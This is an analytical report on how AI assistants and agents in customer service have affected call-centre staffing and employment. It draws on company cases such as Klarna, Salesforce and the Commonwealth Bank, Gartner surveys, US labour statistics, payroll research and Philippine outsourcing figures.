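| Assistance tool at an American software company | 15% more issues resolved an hour | Workers who got it later or never |
| Klarna's forecast for 2024 | $40 million | Klarna's own budget |
| Klarna's filing for 2024 | $39 million | Klarna's own estimate |
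| Klarna in November 2025 | $60 million | Klarna's own estimate, for an unstated period |
| TP | €150–170 million a year | Nothing yet, as it is a target |
| TaskUs | 25–50% | Nothing yet, as it is a prediction |

The two studies with comparison groups measured workers' speed, but not how much money the company saved after paying for the AI. Shortening a chat that costs $6 by 3% saves at most 18 cents. Both studies also tested older systems. Klarna's estimates are for an assistant that works without supervision, which is closer to what most companies want to buy, but nobody outside Klarna can check those estimates.

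A company could get a much better estimate by sending a random 5% of customers straight to a worker. For a month or two, it would add up the cost of every contact, refund and credit in both groups and count how many customers left. Because the assignment is random, both groups would have about the same mix of easy and hard problems, and the company would not have to guess what the AI agent's contacts would otherwise have cost. In the first example, sending 5,000 customers a month to workers would cost an extra $3,400.

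## How employers have changed their staffing

Employers have several ways to turn automated contacts into fewer paid hours, and most do not involve dismissing anyone.

### From fewer contacts to fewer workers

| Route | How fast it works | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Not replacing leavers | As fast as people quit | People who would have got those jobs |
| Hiring freeze | The same, but it also hits teams that need new staff | The same people, and overstretched teams |
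| Moving workers to other jobs | As fast as other departments have vacancies | Outside applicants, and workers who do not suit the new job |
| Cutting an outsourcing contract | When the notice period ends | The provider's workers, often abroad |
| Layoffs | After any notice and consultation | The dismissed workers |

Not replacing leavers works quickly in call centres because so many people leave. Von Maltitz (2026), in *How SA is making new call centre jobs stick with AI*, puts staff turnover in phone work among the highest of any job, though he runs a company that sells to the industry. If nobody new starts, the workforce shrinks like this:

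workers after *m* months = workers at the start × (1 − share who leave each month)^*m*

For a call centre that starts with 1,000 workers, some illustrative rates give these results.

| Share who leave each month | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 941 | 886 | 835 |
| 3% | 833 | 694 | 578 |
| 5% | 735 | 540 | 397 |

If 3% of workers leave each month and none are replaced, a call centre with 1,000 workers shrinks by almost a third in a year without laying anyone off. It would have had to hire 30 people a month to stay at 1,000, so 360 people are not hired that year. They can't know they would have been hired, and redundancy figures don't include them.

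If an employer stops hiring and lets staff numbers fall as people quit, the decline would probably slow down, because new recruits are the most likely to quit and after a year without hiring there are none left. The employer also cannot choose who leaves, so it may lose the people who understand billing disputes and keep those who are best at password resets, which the AI agent now handles.

### What managers report

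Gartner (2025) surveyed 321 customer service leaders in October 2025 and found that 20% had cut staff because of AI. Another 55% said staffing was stable while they served more customers, and 42% of organisations were hiring specialists such as designers of automated conversations.

The 20% is a narrow measure. Gartner reported that 63% of leaders in the same survey were gradually reducing frontline staff by not replacing people who left, and 31% had made layoffs in response to AI or planned to by early 2027. If the 63% and the 55% with stable staffing are both shares of all respondents, at least 18% of leaders gave both answers. Some may have only just stopped replacing leavers, or may have counted reductions they were still planning. Melissa Fletcher of Gartner told CX Dive that reductions were often indirect, because AI had let some employers stop filling vacancies.

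Gartner repeated the survey with 275 leaders the following summer, and *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reported the results in November. This time 21% had cut staff because of AI. If both samples were random, chance alone could produce a difference of about six percentage points, so the surveys show no clear change in the share of employers making cuts.

In the later survey, a hiring freeze was the most common way to shrink the workforce, at 45%, while 39% were moving workers to other parts of the business and 20% used forced reductions. The survey also found that 71% were moving workers into different roles within customer service, which need not reduce the total.

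Among the employers that had cut staff because of AI, the average reduction was 16.7% over 18 months. A call centre could achieve that without a single layoff if about 1% of its workers left each month and it replaced none of them. Averaged over everyone in the survey, the reduction is much smaller:

21% × 16.7% ≈ 3.5%

This calculation counts every employer equally, whether it has 50 workers or 5,000, so it does not estimate how many jobs the industry has lost. If the employers that made cuts had 5,000 workers each and the others had 500, the same answers would mean a loss of 12% of all jobs. With the sizes reversed, the loss would be 0.4%. The calculation also assumes no change at the other 79% of employers, although some will have grown and others shrunk for other reasons. It also relies on managers to judge what they would have done without AI.

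### Salesforce

Salesforce began using its Agentforce software to answer questions on its own support website in early 2025. That August its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast that he had reduced the support team from 9,000 people to about 5,000 because "I need less heads". According to *Salesforce 'Needs Less Heads,' So It Cut 4,000 Jobs* (Shein, 2025), support costs had fallen by 17% since the start of the year.

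Salesforce says its support team shrank gradually, although many reports treated the change as 4,000 layoffs. A spokesperson said that support cases had fallen, so the company no longer needed to replace support engineers who left, and that it had moved hundreds of people into sales, consulting and similar work. In a later account, Salesforce again attributed the smaller team to people leaving and changing jobs.

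Those two routes may not explain the whole reduction. If "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, more than 3,000 jobs disappeared in some other way. For resignations to account for them, a third of the team would have had to quit within about a year, the period Benioff's comparison covered. That seems high for software support engineers, some of whom had done the job for seven or eight years. Layoffs or cuts in contract staff could account for the rest.

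Costs also fell much less than staff numbers, which dropped by 44%. A steady decline in staff would help explain the difference, because the average number of workers over the period would have been only 22% lower than at the start. Running the AI agent costs money too.

Workers who moved could find themselves in a very different job. Salesforce describes a support engineer, Ankita Piludaria, who joined a team that persuades customers to renew their contracts. She had to learn about pricing and revenue targets, but when a customer wanted to leave because of a technical fault, she knew how to get it fixed. The company gave staff time to train during working hours. It says it has hired thousands of people outside support, but does not describe rehiring within it.

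Benioff said that AI and people had each handled about 1.5 million conversations, with almost identical satisfaction scores. Salesforce later said that Agentforce resolved 63% of questions. As at Klarna, the software probably received the easier questions, so the satisfaction scores cannot show that service stayed as good. Salesforce also sells Agentforce, which gives it a reason to present the results favourably. Mitchell (2025) reports in *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* that a former employee called Benioff's account a lie and the company's AI "not ready for primetime".

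Mitchell also says that ServiceNow, a competitor, had held its number of support staff steady even though its AI agents kept 75% of queries from reaching them.

### Uber and Sky

On 22 July 2026 Uber said it had cut 10% of the jobs in community operations, its customer service division. The company wanted to "simplify operations, strengthen in-person collaboration, and continue to embrace AI", according to a Bloomberg report published in The Star, *Uber cuts 10% of customer service jobs to ‘embrace’ AI* (2026). Uber had not previously linked layoffs to AI. It does not publish the size of the division, so the number of people affected is unknown.

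The head of the division, Megha Yethadka, told staff in a memo that it had become "too complex and siloed" and that Uber could not build advanced technology on "fragmented processes". By her account, Uber cut jobs partly to prepare for AI, rather than because AI had already taken over a tenth of the work. Uber also required remote staff to move to an office, which could shrink the team further if some left rather than relocate.

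Six weeks later Uber announced that it would cut 10% of its entire workforce of about 36,600. This time it did not cite AI, according to Axios' *Uber to cut 10% of workforce* (2026). Its reasons were otherwise much the same: fewer layers of management, simpler teams and almost no remote work. Uber might therefore have cut at least some of the customer service jobs even without AI.

Uber's July statements included no figures on waiting times or repeat contacts and no plan to move the affected workers to other jobs. The Next Web's *Uber cuts 10% of customer-service jobs* (2026) said it would become clear over the following quarters whether the change improved service or merely reduced the payroll.

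In March 2025 Sky, a British television and telecoms company, put 2,000 call-centre jobs at risk, about 7% of its workforce. It planned to close three of its ten British customer service centres, in Stockport, Sheffield and Leeds, and to reduce two others. Sky attributed the cuts to customers' changing preferences and a decline in calls, according to the BBC's *Sky says 2,000 jobs at risk at customer service sites*. It promised to invest in "cutting-edge digital technology" but did not name AI.

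Sky expected calls to fall from 25 million a year to about 17 million by 2029, according to Advanced Television's *2,000 jobs at risk at Sky* (2025). That is a fall of roughly 9% a year. A company could match that decline by not replacing leavers, as long as 9% of its staff left each year, but it would still be paying for rent and managers at ten partly empty centres. Closing a centre saves those costs too, but everyone who works there loses their job or has to move, however high staff turnover is.

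Sky put the number of jobs at risk at 2,000 before it consulted its staff, so fewer people may have lost their jobs. The forecast would not be a good measure of service, since some of the eight million calls may become online chats that still need a worker.

### Is AI the real reason?

An employer may blame AI for a cut it would have made anyway. Investors would rather hear that a company is adopting AI than that it hired too many people or that sales are weak, and a company that sells AI software, such as Salesforce, can use its own job cuts to advertise it. Gartner (2026) judged in February that wider economic conditions had influenced most of the recent job cuts in customer service, and that automation alone did not explain them.

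AI can also cause job losses without doing any of the work. *Workforce cuts risk undermining AI investments* (Woollacott, 2026) reports Gartner research indicating that many companies cut staff to pay for their AI projects. The software may or may not replace those workers later.

Some employers have reason to play down AI's role in job cuts, since it could provoke a union or worry customers who already dislike chatbots. The hotel company Hyatt cut 30% of its own support staff in the Americas in 2025 and said this had nothing to do with AI. Carey (2026) reports in *AI Is No Longer Just Assisting Agents* that Hyatt was also automating reservation changes and requests for receipts, and that the head of its AI team called lower support costs "clearly a driver". Both statements can be true if the automation came later or affected other workers.

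Monthly figures for how many contacts reached workers before the cut would help outsiders judge these claims. If contacts fell before the cut and waiting times stayed the same after it, automation is a plausible explanation. If contacts were steady or rising, the employer was either counting on future automation or accepting worse service to save money. Employers rarely publish such figures, but in one Australian case a union dispute revealed some of the facts.

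### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In June 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia began answering its main customer line with a "voice bot". The system asked callers what they wanted and sent them to a specialist where necessary, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. In July the bank said it no longer needed 45 customer service workers. The Finance Sector Union put the total job cuts at 90 in *CBA axes jobs for AI and offshoring*, and accused the bank of also moving work abroad.

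The bank said the bot had reduced the number of calls. Its workers told the union that calls were increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. The union says the bank would not release its call figures, so the union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

On 21 August the bank reversed the decision. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. It apologised to the workers, who could keep their jobs, move to another job in the bank or leave with a redundancy payment. According to the Finance Sector Union's *WIN*, managers admitted they had not properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months.

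Calls rose after the bot was introduced, and some reports said it had caused the increase. The evidence doesn't establish that, and calls might have risen even more without the bot. Within weeks of the launch, the bank either mistook a temporary fall in calls for a permanent one or saw a fall that hadn't happened. The 45 jobs were less than 2% of the roughly 2,400 in its contact centres, so the case is a better example of poor planning than of a failed attempt to replace staff with AI.

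### The jobs that surveys of managers can miss

A year later the same bank made a much larger cut, and this time did not reverse it. Hundreds of people who answered its online chats lost their jobs, many of them at a call centre near Johannesburg run by the outsourcing provider Nutun. Workers said that AI was taking over more and more of their chats as the bank scaled back its contract, according to Bloomberg's reporting, which Brunskill summarises in *CBA replaced hundreds of offshore roles with AI; Bloomberg*. One source expected the bank to save tens of millions of dollars a year.

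The bank said that about 85% of self-service messaging chats in May 2026 were resolved within the messaging channel. That figure covers only self-service chats, and it may be closer to the share that stayed in the channel than the share in which the customer's problem was solved. The bank also said it had added more than 140 jobs at its Australian call centres in six months. The software may have handled the chats well while phone calls still needed staff.

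A manager at such a company could truthfully say that AI had not reduced the number of workers. Suppose a bank employs 2,400 call-centre workers and pays a provider for another 600. If the bank hires 140 people and the provider loses 300, its own workforce grows by 6% while the total falls by 5%. Whether the bank appears among Gartner's 21% depends on whether the manager counts the provider's staff.

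Outsourced workers also have less power to challenge a decision. The 45 Australians had a union that could take their employer to the tribunal. According to People Matters' *CBA cuts hundreds of offshore contractor roles as AI expands*, the consultation and redundancy duties in Australia's Fair Work Act generally don't cover contractors.

Counting employees and contractors together captures job cuts in both groups. Information Age cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft's customer service workforce, including contractors, had fallen by a fifth over several years, from about 50,000 to 40,000. The figure does not show how much of the reduction was due to AI or how many of these workers Microsoft had employed directly.

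### How much rehiring?

In the same February announcement, Gartner predicted that by 2027 half of the companies that had attributed staff cuts to AI would rehire people to do similar work under different job titles. In the later survey, 7% of leaders said their organisation had rehired people after earlier cuts, and 11% planned to within 18 months. Gartner presented these figures as early support for its prediction.

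The percentages refer to all 275 leaders, while the prediction concerns only organisations that cut staff because of AI. If every organisation that had rehired was among the 21% that made such cuts, then a third of that group (7 ÷ 21) had rehired. The true share could be lower, because some may have rehired after cuts unrelated to AI. To reach half, the figure would have to rise from 7% to 10.5% of all leaders, which is possible if about a third of those planning to rehire do so in time. The survey took place in July and August 2026, according to the French article *Bien que l'on s'attende à ce que l'IA entraîne une réduction*, so some of the plans extend into early 2028.

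The prediction could come true without half the jobs coming back, because a company that refills ten of the 200 jobs it cut counts the same as one that refills them all. Klarna's new remote workers could count as rehiring, although its AI assistant was taking on more work at the same time. The Commonwealth Bank's new Australian jobs might count too, although they do not help the people in Johannesburg.

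High turnover makes the figures even harder to interpret. A call centre that loses 3% of its workers a month without replacing them shrinks from 1,000 to 833 in six months. If it wants to stay at that size, it then has to hire 25 people a month. A manager might call this rehiring even if the AI agent works as well as the company hoped.

Gartner (2026) predicted in October that by 2029 employers across all occupations will rehire 30% of the employees they dismissed and replaced with AI, often at a higher cost, unless they plan their staffing better. If a call centre dismisses 100 people and later rehires 30, recruitment and training would cost $300,000–600,000, based on the industry estimates of $10,000–20,000 per worker cited earlier. At the median American pay for customer service representatives, the 70 jobs that stay empty would save about $3.1 million a year, before subtracting severance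 pay and the cost of the AI. An employer might therefore cut too many jobs and still save money, while its customers wait longer until it rehires.

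## Employment in the United States and in outsourcing countries

When a company replaces workers at home with an outsourcing provider abroad, the jobs move from one country's statistics to another's, so national counts should be read together. The United States has lost customer service jobs since 2023, while the Philippines is still adding them, though more slowly. By one estimate, the worldwide total has been falling since the end of 2023.

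### The American count

The number of customer service representatives in the United States fell by 130,180, or 4.8%, between May 2024 and May 2025, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures reported in Gizmodo's *American Jobs with AI Exposure Really Are Starting to Disappear, Data Show*. That implies a drop from about 2.71 million to 2.58 million. Employment across all occupations grew by 0.8% over the same period.

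The Bureau had earlier named 18 occupations that it thought AI might affect, including customer service representatives, paralegals and interpreters. Together they shrank by only 0.2%, but by 1.6% without medical secretaries, whose numbers were growing strongly. Customer service did much worse than the average occupation on the list.

The annual figure comes from a survey of about 1.1 million workplaces, which the Bureau contacts in batches over three years, using a statistical model to bring the older answers up to date. This gives a large enough sample to measure hundreds of occupations, but makes it harder to tell when employment changed. The Bureau warns that the survey is less suited to comparing one year with another. Some of the 130,180 lost jobs may have gone before May 2024, and not all of them were in call centres.

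Most of the fall came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. From 2019 to 2023 the survey's total stayed between roughly 2.8 and 2.9 million. The trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026) cites an official figure of 2,859,000 for 2023 and dates the decline from 2024. If that figure comes from the same survey, the occupation lost almost 10% of its jobs in two years.

However, the Bureau had already projected in September 2022 that the occupation would shrink by 4% between 2021 and 2031, mainly because customers were doing more for themselves online. Language models may have sped up a decline that would have happened anyway, but the totals can't show by how much.

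### The projection for 2035

To project employment, the Bureau first estimates how many people will be available for work and how much the economy will produce. It then estimates employment in each industry and each occupation's share of those jobs. Its analysts lower an occupation's share if they expect technology to replace some of the work.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the United States will lose 141,800 customer service representative jobs between 2025 and 2035, a fall of 5.3%, while total employment grows by 3.5%. In its *Occupations with the largest job declines*, only cashiers and general office clerks lose more jobs. Employment is projected to fall by 13.2% for bank tellers and by 17.5% for order clerks, who take customers' orders.

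The survey recorded almost as large a loss in one year as the Bureau projects for ten. The projected loss would come on top of the recorded one, because the projection starts from the lower level of 2025. If the occupation kept shrinking by 4.8% a year, it would lose 39% of its jobs by 2035. One year's fall is a poor basis for a forecast, but the decline would have to slow sharply for the Bureau's projection to be right. WDGC, a consultancy that advises companies on where to put call centres, argues in Contact Center Pipeline that the Bureau underestimates the decline, which may be closer to 10%.

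A shrinking occupation can still have many vacancies. WDGC puts annual turnover in American call centres at 30–45% and expects employers to need more than 750,000 replacements a year. At that rate, employers could have made the whole cut of 130,180 jobs by leaving about one vacancy in six unfilled. Some of the workers being replaced only move to another call centre, so the unfilled jobs would equal a larger share of the number who leave the occupation.

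### Young workers in the payroll data

If employers cut jobs mainly by not replacing people who leave, people looking for their first job should be affected first. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tested this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* with records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms that together employ more than 26 million American workers. Brynjolfsson also led the study of the assistance tool at the software company.

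The payroll study follows a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how far a language model could help with or take over their tasks. Customer service representatives are the second-largest occupation in the most exposed group in these data.

The number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew by about 10%. So for every 100 young people in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, where there would have been 110 if their numbers had kept pace:

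(110 − 89) ÷ 110 = 19%

The same measure was 15% in July 2025, so the gap has continued to widen. Older workers in exposed occupations show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%.

The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. The rate at which young workers left or lost those jobs fell at least as much as in the least exposed jobs, and base pay barely changed. The drop in hiring matches what managers told Gartner about hiring freezes and unfilled vacancies.

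A general hiring slowdown would shrink the youngest group of workers most even without AI, because workers age out of that group. If a call centre employs 100 people aged 22 to 25, spread evenly by age, about 25 of them turn 26 each year. Without recruits, 75 remain after a year even if nobody quits, while the older group grows. Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered this explanation and found that firms had cut the hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI by more than ageing alone would explain. They also found a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that do not need a degree.

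### Customer service in the same data

Customer service workers and software developers are the payroll study's two main case studies, and its appendix tracks customer service workers by age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list customer support among the occupations where employment of early-career workers has fallen substantially. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* (2026), which is updated monthly, contrasts both occupations with home health aides. AI can do little of the aides' work, and the youngest aides have had the largest employment gains of any age group.

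The 19% figure covers all exposed occupations, not customer service alone. Two other findings suggest that customer service may be worse off than the average exposed occupation. The researchers used records of requests to Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work through tasks with it. Employment of young workers fell only in the first group. In the more recent records, customer service representatives are one of the main examples of that group.

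Experience may also protect customer service workers less, because employers rarely require a degree for call-centre work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that experience protects workers without a degree less, since in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have one, the gap between more and less exposed jobs extends to people up to the age of 30. The best call-centre workers also gained little from assistance tools that passed their methods on to newcomers.

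The official survey also suggests that the losses were not limited to workers under 26. Employment in the occupation fell by almost 5% in one year, which would be hard to explain if only those workers were affected, unless they made up a very large share of the occupation. The two sources cover different firms and periods, so this is only an indication.

### Interest rates and other explanations

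Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their results are descriptive and do not estimate the effect of AI. *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), by Google economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, proposes rising interest rates as another explanation. The US central bank began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates make companies more cautious about hiring, and some of the deterioration in exposed jobs began before language models could have caused it.

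The Stanford researchers reply that exposed occupations are, if anything, less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for example, depends heavily on borrowing but is hardly exposed to AI. In a longer series that starts in 2018, young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations did 17.9 percentage points worse than those in the least exposed fifth. The gap was 17.8 points after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. It also kept widening after rates peaked and began to fall.

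That adjustment is weaker than it looks because its measure of sensitivity comes from interest rate changes before 2020 and reflects mostly industries that produce goods. It may miss how the 2022 increases affected banks or software companies, which employ many support workers. The timing is harder for Iscenko and Curto Millet to explain, because an effect of higher rates should fade as rates come down.

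The pandemic also complicates the comparison. Exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020, when office workers, unlike waiters, could work from home. Relative to the least exposed jobs, these occupations gained about 13 points by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. They were back at their 2018–2019 level around the time ChatGPT appeared and have since fallen about 17 points below it, so a return to normal after the pandemic can't explain the whole decline.

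Adjusting for education changes the estimate most. When the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap falls from 17.9 points to 9.1 and is only weakly significant. The adjustment may remove effects unrelated to AI. For example, if the pandemic damaged recent graduates' education, employers might have become reluctant to hire them. But AI may be best at the knowledge people learn at college, in which case the adjustment also removes part of AI's effect. The true figure could be between 9.1 and 17.9 points, or outside that range.

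Firms in the ADP payroll data also tend to be larger than those in the rest of the economy, and few are in retail, a major employer of customer service representatives. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the payroll data. In the American Community Survey, a large official household survey, it was only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23.1 and 21.3 points. That group includes banks and insurers, so the payroll results are probably a better guide to their call centres than to the economy as a whole.

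The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) says it does not know whether the trend will accelerate, stabilise or reverse.

### A worldwide decline

Revelio Labs, a company that analyses workforce data, estimates that call-centre employment worldwide is 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in only the latest eight of the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

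The decline began in high-income countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to move in step with other office and administrative jobs, but after ChatGPT's launch it stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. A general economic slowdown is therefore a less likely cause, because it should have affected the other office jobs as well. The comparison doesn't rule out causes other than language models that affect call centres in particular, such as better apps or fewer calls as the pandemic ended.

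Revelio builds its estimates largely from online professional profiles. This suits an industry that spans dozens of countries, because people who answer calls for an outsourcing provider appear in the same data as those who work for a bank. But many call-centre workers have no such profile, and those who do may take months to record that they have left a job. Revelio has to correct for both problems, and its corrections are probably less reliable in countries where few people use these sites, so the steady decline over eight quarters is more informative than the exact figure of 5.3%.

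### What the Philippine figures count

In May 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, said of AI in outsourcing, "The technology that was supposed to shrink the industry is fueling its expansion" (Rogelberg, *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*). His main example is the Philippines, where the industry is often estimated to have 2 million workers.

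The Philippine contact-centre association, CCAP, expects the country's outsourcing sector to employ over 2 million people at the end of 2026, according to its *Customer Xperience Capital* (2026). That figure includes software development, medical records and accounting as well as call centres. The wider industry body, IBPAP, put the sector's employment at 1.9 million in 2025, up from 1.82 million in 2024, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippine IT-BPM forecast to exceed 3% global average growth* (2026).

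*PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion* (Quiambao, 2026) reports, using the association's figures, that the contact-centre part of the sector employed 1.68 million people in 2025, up from 1.62 million the year before, and is forecast to employ about 1.73 million in 2026. This part is called "contact center and business process management", so it includes some people who process documents and never speak to a customer. According to AMRO, which monitors the economies of East and South-East Asia, contact centres accounted for 89% of the sector's jobs and 83% of its revenue in 2024.

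All these figures come from bodies that promote the industry, but they agree on growth of about 4% in 2025. That growth is slowing.

| | Revenue growth | Employment growth | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9.2% | 8.2% | 1.0 points |
| 2025 | 5.0% | 4.4% | 0.6 points |
| 2026 (forecast) | 5.3% | 3.6% | 1.7 points |

Employment growth fell by 3.8 percentage points between 2023 and 2025, while revenue growth fell by 4.2 points, so the industry hired more slowly because its sales were growing more slowly. Nearshore Americas' *The Philippine Paradox* (2026), the source of these growth rates, treats them as a sign that employment is no longer growing in line with revenue, but only the forecast for 2026 has sales growth rising while employment growth falls. AI could also have slowed sales growth, if clients needed fewer hours of work or negotiated lower prices.

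In 2022 the industry association IBPAP aimed for 2.5 million workers by 2028. In July 2026 it lowered this target to a range of 1.85 to 2.14 million, or between 3% below and 13% above the 2025 level (IBPAP, 2026). Its president, Jack Madrid, attributed the change to AI, new habits among buyers and competition from other countries, according to Metrobank Wealth Insights' *AI, global competition force Philippines’ IT-BPM industry to cut targets*.

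IBPAP assumes almost the same gain in revenue per worker in its optimistic and pessimistic cases. In 2025 the industry earned about $40.3 billion, or about $21,200 per worker. The range for 2028 implies about $23,400 per worker at the lower end and $23,600 at the upper end, a rise of 10–11% in three years before inflation. Whether the industry loses 50,000 jobs or gains 240,000 therefore depends almost entirely on how much work it can sell.

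### Workers on the bench

Job losses in the Philippines can be slow to appear in the figures. When a foreign client ends a contract, the law lets an employer put workers on "floating status" for up to six months. They remain employed but have no work and usually no pay. Nearshore Americas reports that Wipro, an Indian outsourcing company, did this to about 400 people in Cebu in late 2025, citing poor performance. Workers say that TTEC, an American provider, did the same to at least 1,500 after the telecoms company Verizon ended its contract.

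Unions want to close what they call a loophole. If employers still include floating workers in their headcount, the national total is too high. But it would take about 60,000 floating workers above the usual number to cancel out the growth of 2025, and the known cases total far fewer. Other providers are expanding. Concentrix, for instance, has announced a site in Quezon City with 4,000 jobs.

A survey of Philippine companies that export digital services also suggests that AI has changed jobs less than its spread would imply. Two-thirds said they were actively implementing AI, but only a quarter had seen the structure of jobs shift, according to a World Bank report quoted by Manila Bulletin (2025). The survey does not show how much of their work the AI was doing.

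India has no equally clear count of call-centre workers. Its main technology industry association, Nasscom, put employment in the whole industry at about 5.8 million in the year to March 2025, but most of them work in software and IT services. That total could easily grow even while call-centre employment fell.

Rogelberg also cites unemployment rates in the Philippines and India, but these are a poor measure of job losses in call centres. The Philippines has a labour force of about 50 million. If its contact centres cut a tenth of their workers, or 168,000 people, and none found another job, the unemployment rate would rise by about a third of a percentage point. A rise that small would be hard to distinguish from normal changes in the economy.

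### Can demand grow fast enough?

Slok's argument relies on the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. If AI makes customer service cheaper, companies may buy so much more of it that they need at least as many workers as before. With the software company's 15% gain in productivity, the volume of work would have to rise by 15% to keep the number of jobs the same. If it rose by only 5%, the industry would need about 9% fewer workers (1.05 ÷ 1.15 = 0.91).

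This extra volume has to come from lower prices. When each worker handles 15% more contacts, the labour cost of each contact falls by 13%. If providers pass on the whole saving, a 13% price cut has to bring in 15% more work. If they pass on only half, a 6.5% cut has to bring in the same amount, so clients would have to be about twice as sensitive to price.

The required increase is larger for an AI agent. The agent in the earlier cost example left workers with 60% of the problems, each costing 20% more to handle. If those problems also take 20% more of a worker's time, the total number of problems would have to rise by 39% to keep employment level (1 ÷ (0.6 × 1.2) = 1.39).

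Cheaper customer service could plausibly create some extra demand. A small online shop that offers only email support might add a phone line if it became cheap enough, and a larger company might extend its hours or answer in more languages. But the number of contacts depends mostly on how many customers a company has and how often something goes wrong, which limits how much more service it would buy at a lower price. Philippine job growth alone does not show that total demand has risen.

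Employment in one country can grow while the total shrinks, if work moves there from elsewhere. Suppose an American company has 100 support workers, 60 in the United States and 40 in the Philippines. With a tool that raises each worker's output by 15%, it needs only 87 for the same work. If it also moves work until each country has half the workers, the Philippine team grows from 40 to about 43 and the American team shrinks from 60 to about 43. Someone looking only at the Philippines would see AI use and employment rise together, although the company's total employment had fallen by 13%.

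Call-centre employment can therefore be growing in the Philippines while falling worldwide, as Revelio finds. But Revelio also finds that it has stalled or fallen in middle-income countries, which is harder to reconcile with the Philippine growth. The Philippines could be an exception, taking work from other middle-income countries as well as from rich ones, or one of the two sources could be wrong about the Philippines.

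| Source | Whom it covers | Change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US official survey, reported by Gizmodo | Customer service representatives, including those outside call centres | −4.8%, May 2024 to May 2025 | Combines three years of answers |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Full-time workers in all exposed occupations at firms that use ADP | 19% below expected level for ages 22–25 | Large firms, few retailers |
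| Revelio Labs | Call-centre workers worldwide | −5.3% since December 2023 | Relies largely on online profiles |
| Philippine association, reported by Quiambao | Contact-centre and some back-office workers | +4% in 2025 | Comes from an industry body |

### Offshoring as a cause of American losses

The same movement of work could explain part of the decline in the United States. About three-quarters of the Philippine industry's clients are American, according to the World Bank report in Manila Bulletin. If three-quarters of the 60,000 contact-centre jobs that the Philippines added in 2025 served American clients, and each replaced a job in the United States, they would account for 45,000 of the 130,180 American jobs lost, or about a third.

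This is a generous estimate for the Philippines, because some of those jobs must be new work or work from other countries, and the two periods overlap by only a few months. But American companies also use call centres in many other places, including India, Latin America and South Africa, so offshoring as a whole could explain more than a third.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether outsourcing could explain their results. They found a similar gap among young workers in jobs that people cannot do from home, which are also hard to move abroad. Outsourcing is therefore an unlikely explanation for exposed occupations as a group. The finding is weaker evidence against outsourcing in call centres, which companies were moving abroad long before language models.

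AI may also make offshoring easier. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that labour is easier to trade between countries when language is less of a barrier. Fortune gives the example of eBay, where automatic translation of listings increased exports by 17.5%. In call centres, assistance tools that improve workers' English could have a similar effect. An American job that moved abroad for this reason would count as lost to offshoring, even though AI had made the move possible.

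Companies could do much to settle whether American call-centre work has moved abroad or disappeared by publishing the hours people spend answering their customers in each country, including hours bought from outsourcing providers. If American hours fell by 1,000 and foreign hours rose by 900, most of the work moved abroad. If foreign hours rose by only 100, most of it disappeared, through automation or because fewer customers called.

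### What happened to telephone operators

Machines replaced almost all telephone operators, an earlier group of workers who answered calls for a living. In the 1920s, operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young women in the United States. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T, the dominant telephone company, installed mechanical switches in more than half of the country's network, which let callers dial numbers themselves.

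The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied the consequences in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024). AT&T converted cities at different times, so they could compare young women in cities that had just switched with those in cities that still used operators. They also traced individual operators through census records to see what they were doing ten years later.

Most telephone operators' jobs disappeared after a city switched to automatic exchanges, but women who reached working age afterwards were about as likely to have a job as those before them. More of them became secretaries and typists, and more worked in restaurants and other services, partly in kinds of work that had barely existed before. Women who were already operators when their city switched were more likely, a decade later, to be in a lower-paid job or not working at all than similar women elsewhere.

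American employers have so far mostly hired fewer young people and kept their existing staff, whereas a mechanical switch replaced a city's telephone operators within a short time. Experienced call-centre workers may therefore keep their jobs, as long as the decline is slow enough for employers to cut jobs only as people leave. The closure of a whole site, as at Sky, or the end of an outsourcing contract is more like the mechanical switch, because many workers can lose their jobs at once.

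The early signs for those who do leave resemble what happened to the operators. Revelio Labs looked at call-centre workers in middle-income countries who moved to another job. Only 10.8% went into technical support, software and data, or "customer success" (helping business clients get more out of a product). Median pay in those jobs was 7–13% higher. Half moved to other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less money. These figures leave out anyone who stopped working.

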